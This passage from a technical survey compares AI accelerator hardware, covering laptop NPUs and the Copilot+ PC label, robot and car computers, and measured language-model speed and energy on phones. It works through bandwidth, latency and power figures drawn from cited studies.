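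At first only Qualcomm met the minimum, with the 45 TOPS NPU in its Snapdragon X chips. Intel's Meteor Lake had 11.5 TOPS, and Taka and colleagues give 10 for AMD's first XDNA design. Both companies cleared the minimum with their next NPUs, at 48 TOPS for Intel's Lunar Lake and 50 for AMD's XDNA 2. Since then, only Qualcomm has gone much further, reaching 80 TOPS in the Snapdragon X2 Elite. Intel's following chip, Panther Lake, has 50 TOPS, and AMD kept XDNA 2 for its Ryzen AI 400 series.

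Some new chips don't meet the 40 TOPS requirement. Intel's cheaper Core Series 3 has a single block of 4,096 MAC units, which would have to run at 4.9 GHz to reach 40 TOPS, about two and a half times the clock rate of Lunar Lake's NPU.

### What Windows runs on the NPU

Digital Trends explains that the Copilot assistant doesn't need an NPU because it works over the internet. The label covered a separate set of local features. Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows* describes several, including a file search that understands ordinary language, a tool for relighting photos and an assistant that finds obscure settings. Click to Do summarizes or rewrites text on the screen. Recall, which users have to turn on, keeps a searchable timeline of what they have seen on their PC. In video calls, the NPU can blur the background and remove noise.

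In June 2026, Microsoft stopped requiring an NPU for some of these features. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft is now letting Nvidia GPUs run local AI features* (2026), apps can run Phi Silica, the small language model in Windows, on Nvidia GPUs from the RTX 30 series onward with at least 6 GB of memory. The option is experimental and covers text tasks such as summarizing, but it showed that these tasks had never technically required an NPU.

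The label began to disappear three months later. Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*, reported that Microsoft no longer calls its new Surface computers Copilot+ PCs, although they still support the features. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft is quietly killing the Copilot+ PC brand*, blames much of this on Recall, which Microsoft had to delay and redesign over security concerns. TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026) emphasizes weak demand. People bought these laptops because they needed a new computer, and the new ones happened to have NPUs. Weak demand better explains why other manufacturers also retreated. Dell, for instance, admitted in January that AI alone doesn't sell PCs.

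The 40 TOPS requirement still applies to the features that depend on it. But TechSpot notes that some of the latest Surface models have only 8 GB of memory, partly because of the memory shortage. Those models don't meet the original standard, however fast their NPUs are.

### Intel: a few large engines

Intel builds its NPUs from blocks it calls neural compute engines, each of which combines a matrix unit, vector processors and a scratchpad. When one engine depends on another's results, a barrier makes it wait until they are ready.

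Panther Lake's NPU has three engines instead of Lunar Lake's six, but each has twice as many MAC units, so the total is still 12,288, according to Harold's *Intel NPU5 in Panther Lake*. Its peak speed is slightly higher because it runs at about 2.03 GHz instead of 1.95 GHz.

The main gain was in size, as Intel's *Performance Index* claims over 40% more peak TOPS for the same chip area. HotHardware's *Inside Intel Tech Tour 2025* also describes changes that a TOPS figure doesn't capture. The NPU no longer has to pad layers that have too few channels, so fewer MAC units waste time multiplying zeros. It also computes two common activation functions directly, where Lunar Lake emulated them on its vector processors. Networks that use these functions heavily could speed up by much more than the 4% rise in peak TOPS.

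### AMD: a grid of small cores

XDNA 2 has 32 small cores in four rows and eight columns. Each core has 64 KB of its own memory, and each column adds a 512 KB memory tile and a shim tile that connects to main memory. The cores and memory tiles have 6 MB in total. A block of 128 × 128 8-bit weights takes up 16 KB, so double buffering it uses half of a core's memory.

*Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* describes a CPU core as pulling data when it needs it and XDNA as pushing data. Software sets up a route for every stream of data before the work starts. For a matrix multiplication, the shim tile fetches a large block of weights from main memory and sends it to the memory tile, which passes smaller pieces to the cores. A core can pass a partial sum directly to its neighbor without sending it back through the memory tile.

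Taka and colleagues describe a separate command processor that controls traffic to main memory and can change the routes when the next operation needs a different layout.

### Snapdragon X2 Elite: a larger Hexagon

The Hexagon NPU in the Snapdragon X2 Elite works like the one in Qualcomm's phone chips, with matrix and vector units that share a scratchpad. HotHardware reports that the matrix unit can now apply the activation function itself, which saves a step. The laptop chip also has a large cache that the CPU, GPU and NPU share, with space going to whichever needs it.

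Qualcomm claims that its NPU has 78% more matrix throughput and 127% more bus bandwidth than the previous generation. If both figures are right, the NPU can load about 28% more data per operation than before, which should help it get closer to its peak throughput.

The memory bus of the top model, the X2 Elite Extreme, carries 228 GB per second at its full rate of 9,533 million transfers per second, slightly more than the 224 GB per second that HotHardware lists. During decode, this bandwidth supplies enough 4-bit weights for only about 0.9 TOPS, or roughly 1% of the NPU's peak.

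### Why larger models run on the GPU

The NPU has no bandwidth advantage over an integrated GPU in decode, because both read the same main memory. The GPU also often has more computing power for prefill. The combined peak of Intel's CPU, GPU and NPU rose from 120 TOPS in Lunar Lake to 180 in Panther Lake, but the NPU stayed at about 50, so its share fell from 40% to 28%. AMD puts the same 32-core NPU in chips whose GPUs range from 8 to 40 compute units, so the NPU provides a minor part of the computing power on its largest chips.

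GPUs are also easier to use. Many NPUs accept only certain integer formats, so users have to convert a model or find one that is already converted. On AMD chips, the GPU and NPU need separate software.

*Cascadia (2026)* runs a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters on eleven Panther Lake PCs linked by gigabit Ethernet. It uses the PCs' CPUs and integrated GPUs but not their 50 TOPS NPUs. Each PC handles six of the model's layers and passes the results to the next. Because each PC has 64 GB of memory, the weights must average fewer than six bits each to fit.

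### Shared memory or a separate graphics card

A discrete GPU has its own memory, which is much faster than a laptop's main memory but usually much smaller. The table compares a discrete GPU with four chips that use shared memory. The speed column gives the maximum decode speed for a conventional 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, calculated as memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights.

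| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | 30 billion parameters (15 GB) | Fits 70 billion (35 GB)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Panther Lake, as in *Cascadia* | 64 GB | 154 GB/s | 10 tokens/s | Yes |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme | up to 128 GB | 228 GB/s | 15 tokens/s | Yes, with enough memory |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | up to 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 17 tokens/s | Yes, with enough memory |
| Nvidia RTX Spark | up to 128 GB | about 273 GB/s (estimate) | 18 tokens/s | Yes, with enough memory |
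| Nvidia RTX 5090 for laptops | 24 GB | 896 GB/s | 60 tokens/s | No |

The discrete GPU is by far the fastest until the model no longer fits in its memory. If the GPU holds 20 GB of the 70-billion-parameter model and the CPU runs the other 15 GB from main memory at 100 GB per second, each token takes 22 milliseconds on the GPU and 150 on the CPU, which limits the laptop to about 6 tokens per second. The Ryzen AI Max+ 395 could reach 7, with less than a third of the GPU's bandwidth.

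Mixture-of-experts models benefit even more from shared memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, takes up 60 GB, but generating each token requires reading only 2.5 GB. The Ryzen chip could therefore generate up to about 100 tokens per second with it.

Nvidia's RTX Spark went on sale in Windows laptops on October 16, 2026. AndroidGuys' *Dell, NVIDIA and Microsoft Bring Local Agentic AI to Windows* (2026) lists Dell's version as 17.8 mm thick, with a 20-core CPU, a GPU with up to 6,144 cores and up to 128 GB of shared memory. The bandwidth in the table is an estimate based on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from 2025 with the same core counts and memory capacity.

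Nvidia advertises one petaflop of AI compute for RTX Spark, or 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS). For the DGX Spark, the same figure assumes 4-bit numbers and includes multiplications that the chip skips. If that is also true of RTX Spark, its 8-bit figure without the skipped multiplications is about 250 TOPS, roughly three times that of the Snapdragon's NPU rather than twelve times. RTX Spark computers meet the Copilot+ requirements, according to Huculak, but Nvidia doesn't use the Copilot+ name.

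### The same model on both processors

There is little independent evidence on how laptop NPUs compare with GPUs. In September 2026, *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0 (2026)* still listed the NPUs in Lunar Lake and AMD's Ryzen AI 300 series as not yet benchmarked.

Jun, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroMosaic*, ran language models on the NPU and integrated GPU of AMD chips at the same time, splitting each prompt into pieces and spreading the work across the two. Both processors used the same 4-bit weights. On a chip where the two are fairly evenly matched, using both was up to 1.73 times as fast as the GPU alone and 1.78 times as fast as the NPU alone. If both maximums come from the same model, the GPU was about 3% faster than the NPU. Most of the gain was probably in prefill, since a second processor adds no memory bandwidth.

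Four of the seven researchers work at AMD, so the test isn't fully independent. The team also reports energy savings of up to 45.3%, but that figure is for the combined system and doesn't show how much the NPU saves by itself.

Tests on other hardware suggest that which processor performs better depends on the task. The NPU was faster and used less power in Lee and colleagues' Whisper comparison, while the GPU was faster and used less energy in Bryngelson's decode tests on Macs. These results may not apply to Intel or AMD laptops.

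### Are laptop NPUs underused?

Critics argue that NPUs give people little reason to choose a Windows laptop. Around the time of the Copilot+ launch, StorageReview's writers had tried earlier laptops with NPUs and struggled to find a compelling use for the NPUs. Two years later, most buyers still weren't choosing a laptop for its NPU, and people who ran large models at home mostly used GPUs. Microsoft says the Snapdragon X2 Plus runs a standard AI benchmark up to 95% faster on its NPU than the previous generation, but Huculak (2026) points out in *Snapdragon X2 shows where Microsoft's Windows 11 AI strategy is heading* that this matters only if Windows and its apps use the NPU.

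Defenders of NPUs usually reply that large models are the wrong test. Steven Bathiche, who founded the Microsoft team behind much of the AI in Windows, says a PC with a bigger GPU can shift more of the heavy work to it, while the NPU saves power by running AI in the background.

The Whisper figures give a sense of how much battery life an NPU could save. If live captions kept a GPU busy at 1.99 watts, an NPU that is three times as fast and draws 1.14 watts would be active only a third of the time and average 0.38 watts. A laptop that otherwise draws 6 watts from a 60 watt-hour battery would then last 9.4 hours with the NPU, compared with 7.5 hours with the GPU. For a feature used twice a week, such as relighting a photo, the difference in battery life would be too small to notice.

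This is a good argument for having an NPU, but a weak one for requiring 40 TOPS. A background-blur network that needs a billion operations per frame uses 0.03 TOPS at 30 frames per second, and even Meteor Lake's NPU, at 11.5 TOPS, has hundreds of times that capacity. The higher minimum helps mainly when someone is waiting for a local language model to read a prompt, a step called prefill. For a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1,000-token prompt, prefill takes about 6 trillion operations, or 0.15 seconds at 40 TOPS and 0.52 seconds at 11.5. At half the peak speed, which is more realistic, the wait falls from about a second to 0.3 seconds. That is a noticeable improvement, but an integrated GPU could provide it too, and the extra power it would use matters little for such a short job.

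## AI chips in cars, robots and embedded devices

Delays matter more in a car or robot arm than in a laptop, because the machine keeps moving while its computer works and a correct answer that arrives late may be useless. The hardware ranges from sensors that use milliwatts to driving computers that use hundreds of watts. The smallest devices rely on NPUs, while Nvidia's computers for robots and cars do most of their neural-network arithmetic on a GPU.

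### Microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a complete computer on one chip, cheap enough for a doorbell or a thermostat. It has a few megabytes of memory at most, so it can run only tiny models. Arm licenses an NPU for microcontrollers, the Ethos-U55, with 32 to 256 MAC units. At 400 MHz, the largest version peaks at about 0.2 TOPS, one two-hundredth of the minimum Microsoft requires for Copilot+ PCs.

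*Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) compared this NPU with the CPU on the same development board. For all but the smallest networks, the NPU was 7 to 125 times as fast and cut the energy per inference by a factor of up to 143. If both maximums come from the same network, the NPU drew only about 13% less power than the CPU, so nearly all the energy saving came from finishing sooner. SSD-MobileNet, a network that finds and labels objects in pictures, ran only with the NPU.

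Those energy figures leave out what the board uses while idle, which matters for a sensor that is idle most of the time. Suppose an inference takes 100 millijoules on the CPU and 0.7 on the NPU, and the device idles at 1 milliwatt. If it runs the network once a minute, idling adds 60 millijoules per inference. The total falls from 160 to about 61 millijoules, so the battery lasts about 2.6 times as long, even though the inference itself uses 143 times less energy.

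*Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains the first side-by-side tests of commercial microcontroller NPUs, several of which had no independent benchmarks before.

### Cameras and gateways

Google's Edge TPU, the chip on its Coral boards, performs 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second on about 2 watts. It has roughly 8 MB of on-chip memory for weights, which is enough for many image networks but not for a language model.

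The Hailo-10H, from the Israeli company Hailo, uses about as much power but can also run small language models. All About Circuits gives its typical power as 2.5 watts and its peak performance as 40 TOPS in INT4 or 20 in INT8. Only the INT8 figure is comparable with the 40 TOPS of a Copilot+ laptop. The chip's more important feature is a direct connection to DRAM, which many vision accelerators lack. Raspberry Pi (2026) sells the chip on an add-on board with 8 GB of its own memory, so the host computer doesn't need to hold the model. CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2 review* (2026) used the board with a Raspberry Pi that had only 2 GB. It notes that the board's advertised speed on vision models is about the same as its predecessor's.

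Hailo claims over 10 tokens per second on models with 2 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights, that means reading about 10 GB per second from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters would fit in the board's 8 GB, but at the same reading speed it would generate only about 2.5 tokens per second.

### Robot computers and the Pagoda measurements

Many robots and drones use Nvidia's Jetson computers. Nvidia's *Back to School* lists 8 GB of memory and 102 GB per second of memory bandwidth for the Orin Nano, 64 GB and 205 GB per second for the AGX Orin, and 128 GB and 273 GB per second for the AGX Thor. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion operations per second for the Thor, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and counts skipped multiplications. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists 258 trillion for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, an eighth as much. Memory bandwidth rose by only a third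 from the AGX Orin to the Thor.

The most detailed measurements of time and energy are for the older AGX Orin. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32 GB version with three image networks, a small next-word predictor and BERT Large, a language model with 340 million parameters that answers questions about a text. In tests designed to find the hardware's limits, the GPU reached 14.7 trillion operations per second and read memory at 164 GB per second. At those rates, it must do about 89 operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Two older Jetsons needed only 18 and 27, because arithmetic speed has since grown faster than memory bandwidth.

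None of the five networks came close to 89 operations per byte. The next-word predictor performed 0.7 and BERT about 30, so memory limited them all, and even BERT used less than a tenth of the GPU's measured peak. Memory limited the image networks too, although they reuse their weights heavily. In YOLO, an object detector, weights made up only 2.3% of the memory traffic, and most of the rest was intermediate results. A compiler for an NPU can often keep such results in the scratchpad by fusing layers. Prashanthi and colleagues ran the networks in ordinary PyTorch, mostly with 32-bit numbers, so a carefully optimized program should do better.

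They also split the energy of a run into three parts:

energy = operations × 3.86 pJ + bytes moved × 141 pJ + running time × 17.9 W.

Moving a byte takes nearly 37 times as much energy as one operation. The computer also draws a base load of 17.9 watts, even when idle. One pass through BERT needs 79 billion operations, which take 0.31 joules, and moves 2.6 GB, which takes 0.37 joules. At BERT's measured speed, the pass lasts 62 milliseconds, so the base load adds 1.1 joules, more than the other two parts together. The formula gives a total of 1.8 joules, but the efficiency the team measured implies about 3.5, so the formula is better treated as a lower bound.

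The base load helps explain why a low-power setting can waste energy. At full speed, the Orin drew 62.2 watts and processed a batch of 32 BERT inputs in 1.9 seconds, using about 119 joules. A much slower setting drew 15.6 watts but took 16.7 seconds, using 260 joules. The slower setting is a poor choice for a battery-powered drone, but a sealed box in a hot forest might need it because the box can't get rid of 62 watts of heat.

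Slowing only the GPU can save energy with little delay. In one study, cutting the GPU's clock from 1.3 to 0.3 GHz made MobileNet, a small image network, run less than 1% slower and use 15.4% less energy. ResNet-50 ran 24% slower and used only 5% less energy. The study's model predicted a 17.5% slowdown for ResNet-50, an error large enough to matter when a result is needed by a fixed time.

### Driving computers

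A driving computer processes video from several cameras at once and can use far more power than a phone. Nvidia rates its Drive AGX Orin at 254 INT8 TOPS, with up to 200 GB per second of memory bandwidth. For the newer Drive AGX Thor developer kit, it lists up to 1,000 INT8 TOPS, 273 GB per second and 350 watts. The 1,000 TOPS figure probably includes skipped multiplications, since it is almost exactly twice the 8-bit rate that Xu and colleagues list for the Jetson version. Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride and the Journey chips from China's Horizon Robotics compete in this market. Horizon advertises 560 TOPS for its top model, the Journey 6P.

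An electric car at highway speed uses 15 to 20 kilowatts, so even 350 watts is about 2% of the total. Memory bandwidth is harder to scale. The Thor's is only a fifth higher than that of the Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme, a laptop chip.

Tesla appears to have cancelled AI4.5, the planned successor to its current car chip, AI4, because the new chip's memory bandwidth was too low. The Information reported the cancellation in December 2026 in *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*, relying on two unnamed people, and Tesla has not confirmed it. According to a summary of the report by Faisal (2026), *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, Tesla had switched the design to LPDDR5X to save energy, and the chip then couldn't move data fast enough. About ten days before the report, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that high memory prices would cut AI4.5's memory from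 32 to 24 GB, according to 凤凰网's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026). AI4 has about 16 GB, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*.

The next chip, AI5, will go first into Tesla's Optimus robots and training clusters. Musk says it will have about ten times AI4's computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*. Alvarez's figures in April implied about 144 GB of memory, but by October Musk was promising 72 GB of LPDDR5, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026). The use of LPDDR5 also undermines an earlier bandwidth estimate of 768 to 1,536 GB per second in Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, which assumed AI5 would use faster graphics memory.

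| Hardware | Power | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest model tested or claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Ethos-U55 | milliwatts | a few MB | mostly on-chip | small object detectors |
| Hailo-10H on Raspberry Pi's board | 2.5 W (chip) | 8 GB | about 10 GB/s, implied by its speed | 2 billion parameters (Hailo) |
| Jetson AGX Orin | up to 72 W | 32 or 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 340 million (Prashanthi and colleagues) |
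| Jetson AGX Thor | 40–130 W | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 8 billion (Xu and colleagues) |
| Drive AGX Thor | 350 W (kit) | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | no figure |
| Tesla AI4 | no figure | about 16 GB | no figure | no figure |

The last column reflects what researchers and companies chose to run. Both Jetsons have enough memory for much larger models, but those models may run too slowly for a robot.

### Deadlines and safety

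A car moving at 30 meters per second, or 108 km/h, travels 3 meters during a delay of 100 milliseconds. It then needs 56 meters to stop if it brakes at 8 meters per second squared. If the car would have stopped just short of an obstacle without the delay, it instead hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 3) = 6.9 meters per second, or about 25 km/h.

Average speed is a poor guide to this risk. A network might take 20 milliseconds on most frames but 100 on one frame in a thousand. Its average would still be about 20 milliseconds, but at 30 frames per second, a slow frame would occur about every 33 seconds. Engineers therefore design for the worst case. The NPU's static graph is awkward for language models but helps here because it does the same amount of work every time. Delays can still occur when other processors compete for main memory or when the chip gets hot and slows down.

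A deadline also limits model size. In 50 milliseconds, a Jetson AGX Thor can read at most 13.7 GB from memory. Its 128 GB of memory could hold a conventional model with 200 billion parameters at 4 bits, but reading those weights once would take 366 milliseconds.

Cars and factory machines also expose chips to harsher conditions than phones do. Hailo rates the industrial version of the Hailo-10H for −40 to 85 °C and the automotive version for −40 to 105 °C. Cars stay on the road for ten years or more, so a chip may have to run software its designers couldn't foresee, using only its original memory. Automotive chips also take 12 to 18 months to go from a finished design to volume production, according to Electrek (2026). Musk said in 2024 that AI5 would be in cars in the second half of 2025, but Tesla later moved volume production to mid-2027.

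ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, has four levels of strictness, from ASIL A to ASIL D. At ASIL D, the target is fewer than ten dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours. A million cars that are each driven 500 hours a year could still have up to five such failures annually. Nvidia says it developed the Drive AGX Thor for ASIL D, but this does not mean that a complete car using it has passed certification.

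Chip makers look for hardware faults by doing the same work twice. The Drive AGX Orin has a "safety island" with four pairs of small CPU cores. The two cores in each pair run the same instructions in lockstep and compare results, so a difference reveals a fault. The Thor kit also has a separate safety microcontroller. Tesla puts two identical chips on its car computer so that one can take over if the other fails. This works fully only if each chip has enough memory and speed to drive the car alone. None of these measures helps when the hardware works but the neural network classifies a truck as sky, because both copies make the same error.

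### A vision-language-action model on a robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the basket", and outputs movements. *VLALagBench* (2026) describes the usual design, a vision-language model followed by an action expert, a network that plans several movements at once. Each series of movements is called an action chunk.

Xu and colleagues timed 18 of these models on a Jetson AGX Thor, including π0.5, which has 4.1 billion parameters. When π0.5 runs, the CPU prepares two camera images and the instruction, then copies them to the GPU. A vision encoder turns the images into tokens, and the language model processes these tokens together with the instruction in a single prefill pass. The action expert then starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes into a chunk of ten actions, which the CPU converts into commands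 for the robot.

The whole process took 318 milliseconds at first. Compiling the model, fusing its operations and storing its weights in 4 bits cut this to 44 milliseconds. The vision encoder took about 6 of those milliseconds, prefill took about 15, and the action expert and the CPU's work took most of the rest. The 4-bit version produced slightly different movements, so it may not be as good at the task.

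The action expert takes a lot of time for its size because it reads its weights again on every pass. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimated that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, would take 53 milliseconds on the same computer. The action expert accounts for half of that time, though it has only 300 million of the model's 2.7 billion parameters.

The number of passes affects speed more than the size of the model does. VLA-0, which has slightly fewer parameters than π0.5, writes its movements as 208 text tokens, one after another. It took 6.3 seconds to produce eight actions, which the robot would carry out in 0.4 seconds. Before optimization, only 10 of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested produced actions as fast as the robot used them. The CPU can also be the bottleneck. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, preparing the inputs took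 39% of the time, and waking idle CPU threads took a third of that.

### What can move to a server

A slow task can tolerate some delay. *vla.cpp* (2026) tested a robot arm that carries out 25 actions at 20 per second, then requests the next 25 and waits. If each request takes L seconds, the arm averages 25 ÷ (L + 1.25) actions per second. L ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, depending on the software and hardware running the model, and the measured rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second as L increased. By the same formula, a server with 40 milliseconds of computing time and 100 milliseconds of network delay would allow about 18 actions per second, which is good enough for moving a cup on an empty table.

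The robot could also request the next chunk while it carries out the current one, which hides the delay, but its movements would then depend on older pictures. In its standard configuration, π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, or 2.5 seconds of movement. A chunk this long helps the robot move smoothly, but if someone moves the cup just after the camera takes its picture, the arm may reach for the old position for more than two seconds.

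Balance, collision avoidance and emergency stops have to run on the robot itself, because it needs them most when something unexpected happens, and the connection may fail at the same moment. Xu and colleagues also mention privacy as a reason to keep camera images on the robot. A server can plan long tasks or describe scenes if the robot can stop safely without it. Nvidia similarly separates real-time control from high-level reasoning, which can take longer.

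A single computer can also run movement control and scene description at different speeds. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) does this for drones, using a Jetson AGX Orin. Choosing a movement takes 51 milliseconds, while describing the scene in one sentence takes about 150. If the drone had to finish a description before every movement, it could react fewer than seven times per second instead of almost 20. The system therefore gives movement priority and produces descriptions in the background, so a server could take over that task without slowing the controls.

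Even a fast server on Earth is too far away to closely control a rover on the Moon, because a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) ran its model on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, in 225 milliseconds, about twice the calculated minimum of 108. The calculated minimum for a Jetson AGX Thor is 340 milliseconds. By the study's figures, the Thor has slightly more 16-bit computing power than the desktop card, but its memory is less than a sixth as fast. If the Thor also took twice its minimum, the rover could update its plan only about 1.5 times a second.

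## Measured speed, energy use and heat on phones

Dividing memory bandwidth by the size of a model gives the highest possible decode speed, and real software always falls short of it. Cai and colleagues measured the shortfall on four phones with Snapdragon chips from 2023 to 2025. They tested five programs for running language models and five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in more than 400 configurations. All the models had 4-bit weights, and the main tests used prompts and answers of 256 tokens each. Counters in the phones recorded the energy used by the whole chip and by the CPU, GPU and NPU.

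The table gives results for one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, on one phone, the OnePlus 15. GENIE is Qualcomm's software, MNN is Alibaba's, and llama.cpp and MLLM are community projects. Energy figures are for the whole chip, in millijoules (mJ) per token.

| Processor and program | Prefill, tokens/s | Decode, tokens/s | Prefill energy | Decode energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, llama.cpp | 300 | 56 | 15 mJ | 97 mJ |
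| GPU, llama.cpp | 755 | 50 | 11 mJ | 140 mJ |
| NPU, GENIE | 1,464 | 23 | 5.6 mJ | 320 mJ |
| NPU, MNN | 701 | 10 | 8.1 mJ | 250 mJ |
| NPU, llama.cpp | 115 | 33 | 76 mJ | 160 mJ |
| NPU, MLLM with W4A16 | 967 | 34 | 4.1 mJ | 87 mJ |

With GENIE, the NPU read the prompt almost five times as fast as the CPU but generated text less than half as fast.

### Bandwidth explains only part of the decode gap

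Cai and colleagues measured memory speeds on a different phone, the Xiaomi 15, of 57 to 60 GB per second for the CPU and about 40 for the NPU's direct path. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 0.75 GB of weights at 4 bits, so these rates allow at most 76 to 80 tokens per second on the CPU and 53 on the NPU. The actual speeds were 54 and 21. The CPU was therefore 2.6 times as fast as the NPU, but the difference in bandwidth accounts for a ratio of only about 1.5.

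During decode, attention consists of many small multiplications that read the KV cache, and the NPU often stalls while it waits for the data. These multiplications took roughly 10 to 13 times as long on the NPU as on the CPU.

Dispatching operations to the NPU also slows decoding. Each token needed about 533 separate operations, many of which took 1 to 3 microseconds to compute but 20 to 30 microseconds for the round trip between CPU and NPU. At 25 microseconds each, the round trips add up to 13 milliseconds per token, which would limit decoding to 75 tokens per second even if everything else were instantaneous. This breakdown uses llama.cpp's operation names. GENIE runs the whole model as one graph and should avoid most of this delay, but it wastes time computing over empty positions in its fixed-size cache.

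### A tenfold difference between programs

GENIE's prefill was nearly 13 times as fast as that of llama.cpp, which didn't use the NPU's matrix unit. In a separate test, that unit reached 7.96 trillion FP16 operations per second, compared with 0.33 trillion for the vector unit that llama.cpp used. For a matrix multiplication over 256 tokens, llama.cpp needed about 27 to 31 times as many clock cycles as Qualcomm's code, but the two were about equal at four tokens or fewer.

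That is why llama.cpp keeps up in decode. It may even be faster, because the paper gives its decode speed as 22.8 tokens per second in the text but 33.3 in the results table.

MNN's prefill was about half as fast as GENIE's because MNN runs attention on the CPU. Attention took only 1% of MNN's running time, so most of the slowdown came from handing work between processors.

In the paper's table, llama.cpp processed 755 prompt tokens per second on the GPU, while another program, MLC-LLM, processed only 42. That gap is larger than the one on the NPU, although the paper presents such large gaps as a particular problem of NPUs. A slow result on any of these processors may therefore be due more to the program than to the hardware.

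The NPU's peak speed is uncertain. In an INT8 test, the matrix unit of the Xiaomi 15's chip reached 16 TOPS, about a quarter of the 65 TOPS that *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* lists for the chip, though the test may not have used the whole NPU. For the previous chip, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, that paper lists 45 TOPS, while *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* lists 73 TOPS.

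### Tokens per battery charge

GENIE used 0.32 joules per generated token on the NPU, compared with 0.097 for llama.cpp on the CPU. The NPU run took longer and also drew more power, averaging about 7.4 watts compared with 5.4 for the CPU run, calculated by multiplying energy per token by speed.

The Xiaomi 15 Pro has a 6,100 mAh battery, which stores about 85,000 joules. If the chip used all of it for decode, one charge would produce about 265,000 tokens with GENIE on the NPU and 875,000 with llama.cpp on the CPU. At 500 tokens per answer, that is roughly 530 answers with GENIE and 1,750 with llama.cpp. Both numbers would be lower in practice because the screen and the rest of the phone also use power.

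The NPU uses about 9 millijoules less than the CPU per prompt token but 223 more per generated token, so it uses less energy overall only if the prompt is at least 24 times as long as the answer. For the 1,000-token email with a 50-token summary, the ratio is 20, and the NPU uses 22 joules compared with the CPU's 20.

Using the NPU for prefill and the CPU for decode would cut the total energy to about 10 joules. However, this split can use more memory, because the two processors may need separate copies of the weights in different layouts. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* measured over 6 GB of memory use for a similar split with Qwen2.5-1.5B, about twice as much as for the NPU alone.

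### The NPU does better with integer activations

The first three NPU rows in the table use floating-point activations. The last uses W4A16, which converts activations to 16-bit integers, and in that row the NPU no longer uses more energy than the CPU. MLLM on the NPU used 87 millijoules per generated token, while the three CPU programs used 92 to 97. It was still slower than llama.cpp on the CPU. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the CPU remained somewhat faster and more energy-efficient.

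On the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the NPU was the fastest processor in both phases. GENIE with W4A16 generated 16.8 tokens per second on the OnePlus 15, compared with 14.3 for the best CPU program and 13.4 for the best GPU program. It used about 400 millijoules per token, close to the CPU's 390 to 440. But model size alone doesn't determine which processor is fastest. With the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini on the Xiaomi 15, the NPU generated 12.6 tokens per second with W4A16, while the CPU generated 22.4 without W4A16.

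The 7-billion-parameter result also shows that the NPU's slow direct path to memory doesn't cap generation speed. GENIE generated 13.6 tokens per second with this model on the Xiaomi 15. At that speed, reading 3.5 GB of weights for each token requires 48 GB per second, more than the direct path delivers. GENIE must therefore use the two-step route through the scratchpad, which allows up to 74 GB per second when copying and reading overlap and about 44 GB per second when they don't.

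W4A16 loses some accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 13.6 in the best CPU version to 16.3, which means the typical probability the model gave the correct next token fell from about 7.4% to 6.1%. Across the five models, perplexity increased by 10% to 42%. GENIE fixes one scale factor in advance for a whole block of activations, which can contain 262,144 numbers, so a single outlier can greatly reduce accuracy. The W4A16 versions also stored the KV cache in 8 bits, which probably accounts for part of the accuracy loss and part of the speedup.

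The finding that CPUs are best for decode depends heavily on the number format. It holds for small models with floating-point activations, but a developer who can accept lower accuracy has good reason to use the NPU for both prefill and decode.

### Fewer cores and lower clock rates

CPU cores spend much of their time waiting for memory during decode, so using more of them can waste energy without adding speed. Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a Huawei Mate 40 Pro. Using four cores, MNN generated 21.7 tokens per second at 403 millijoules per token. On two medium-sized cores, it generated 20.6 tokens per second at 300 millijoules per token, using about a quarter less energy per token for a 5% loss of speed. llama.cpp used all eight cores and did worst, with 10.2 tokens per second at 860 millijoules per token.

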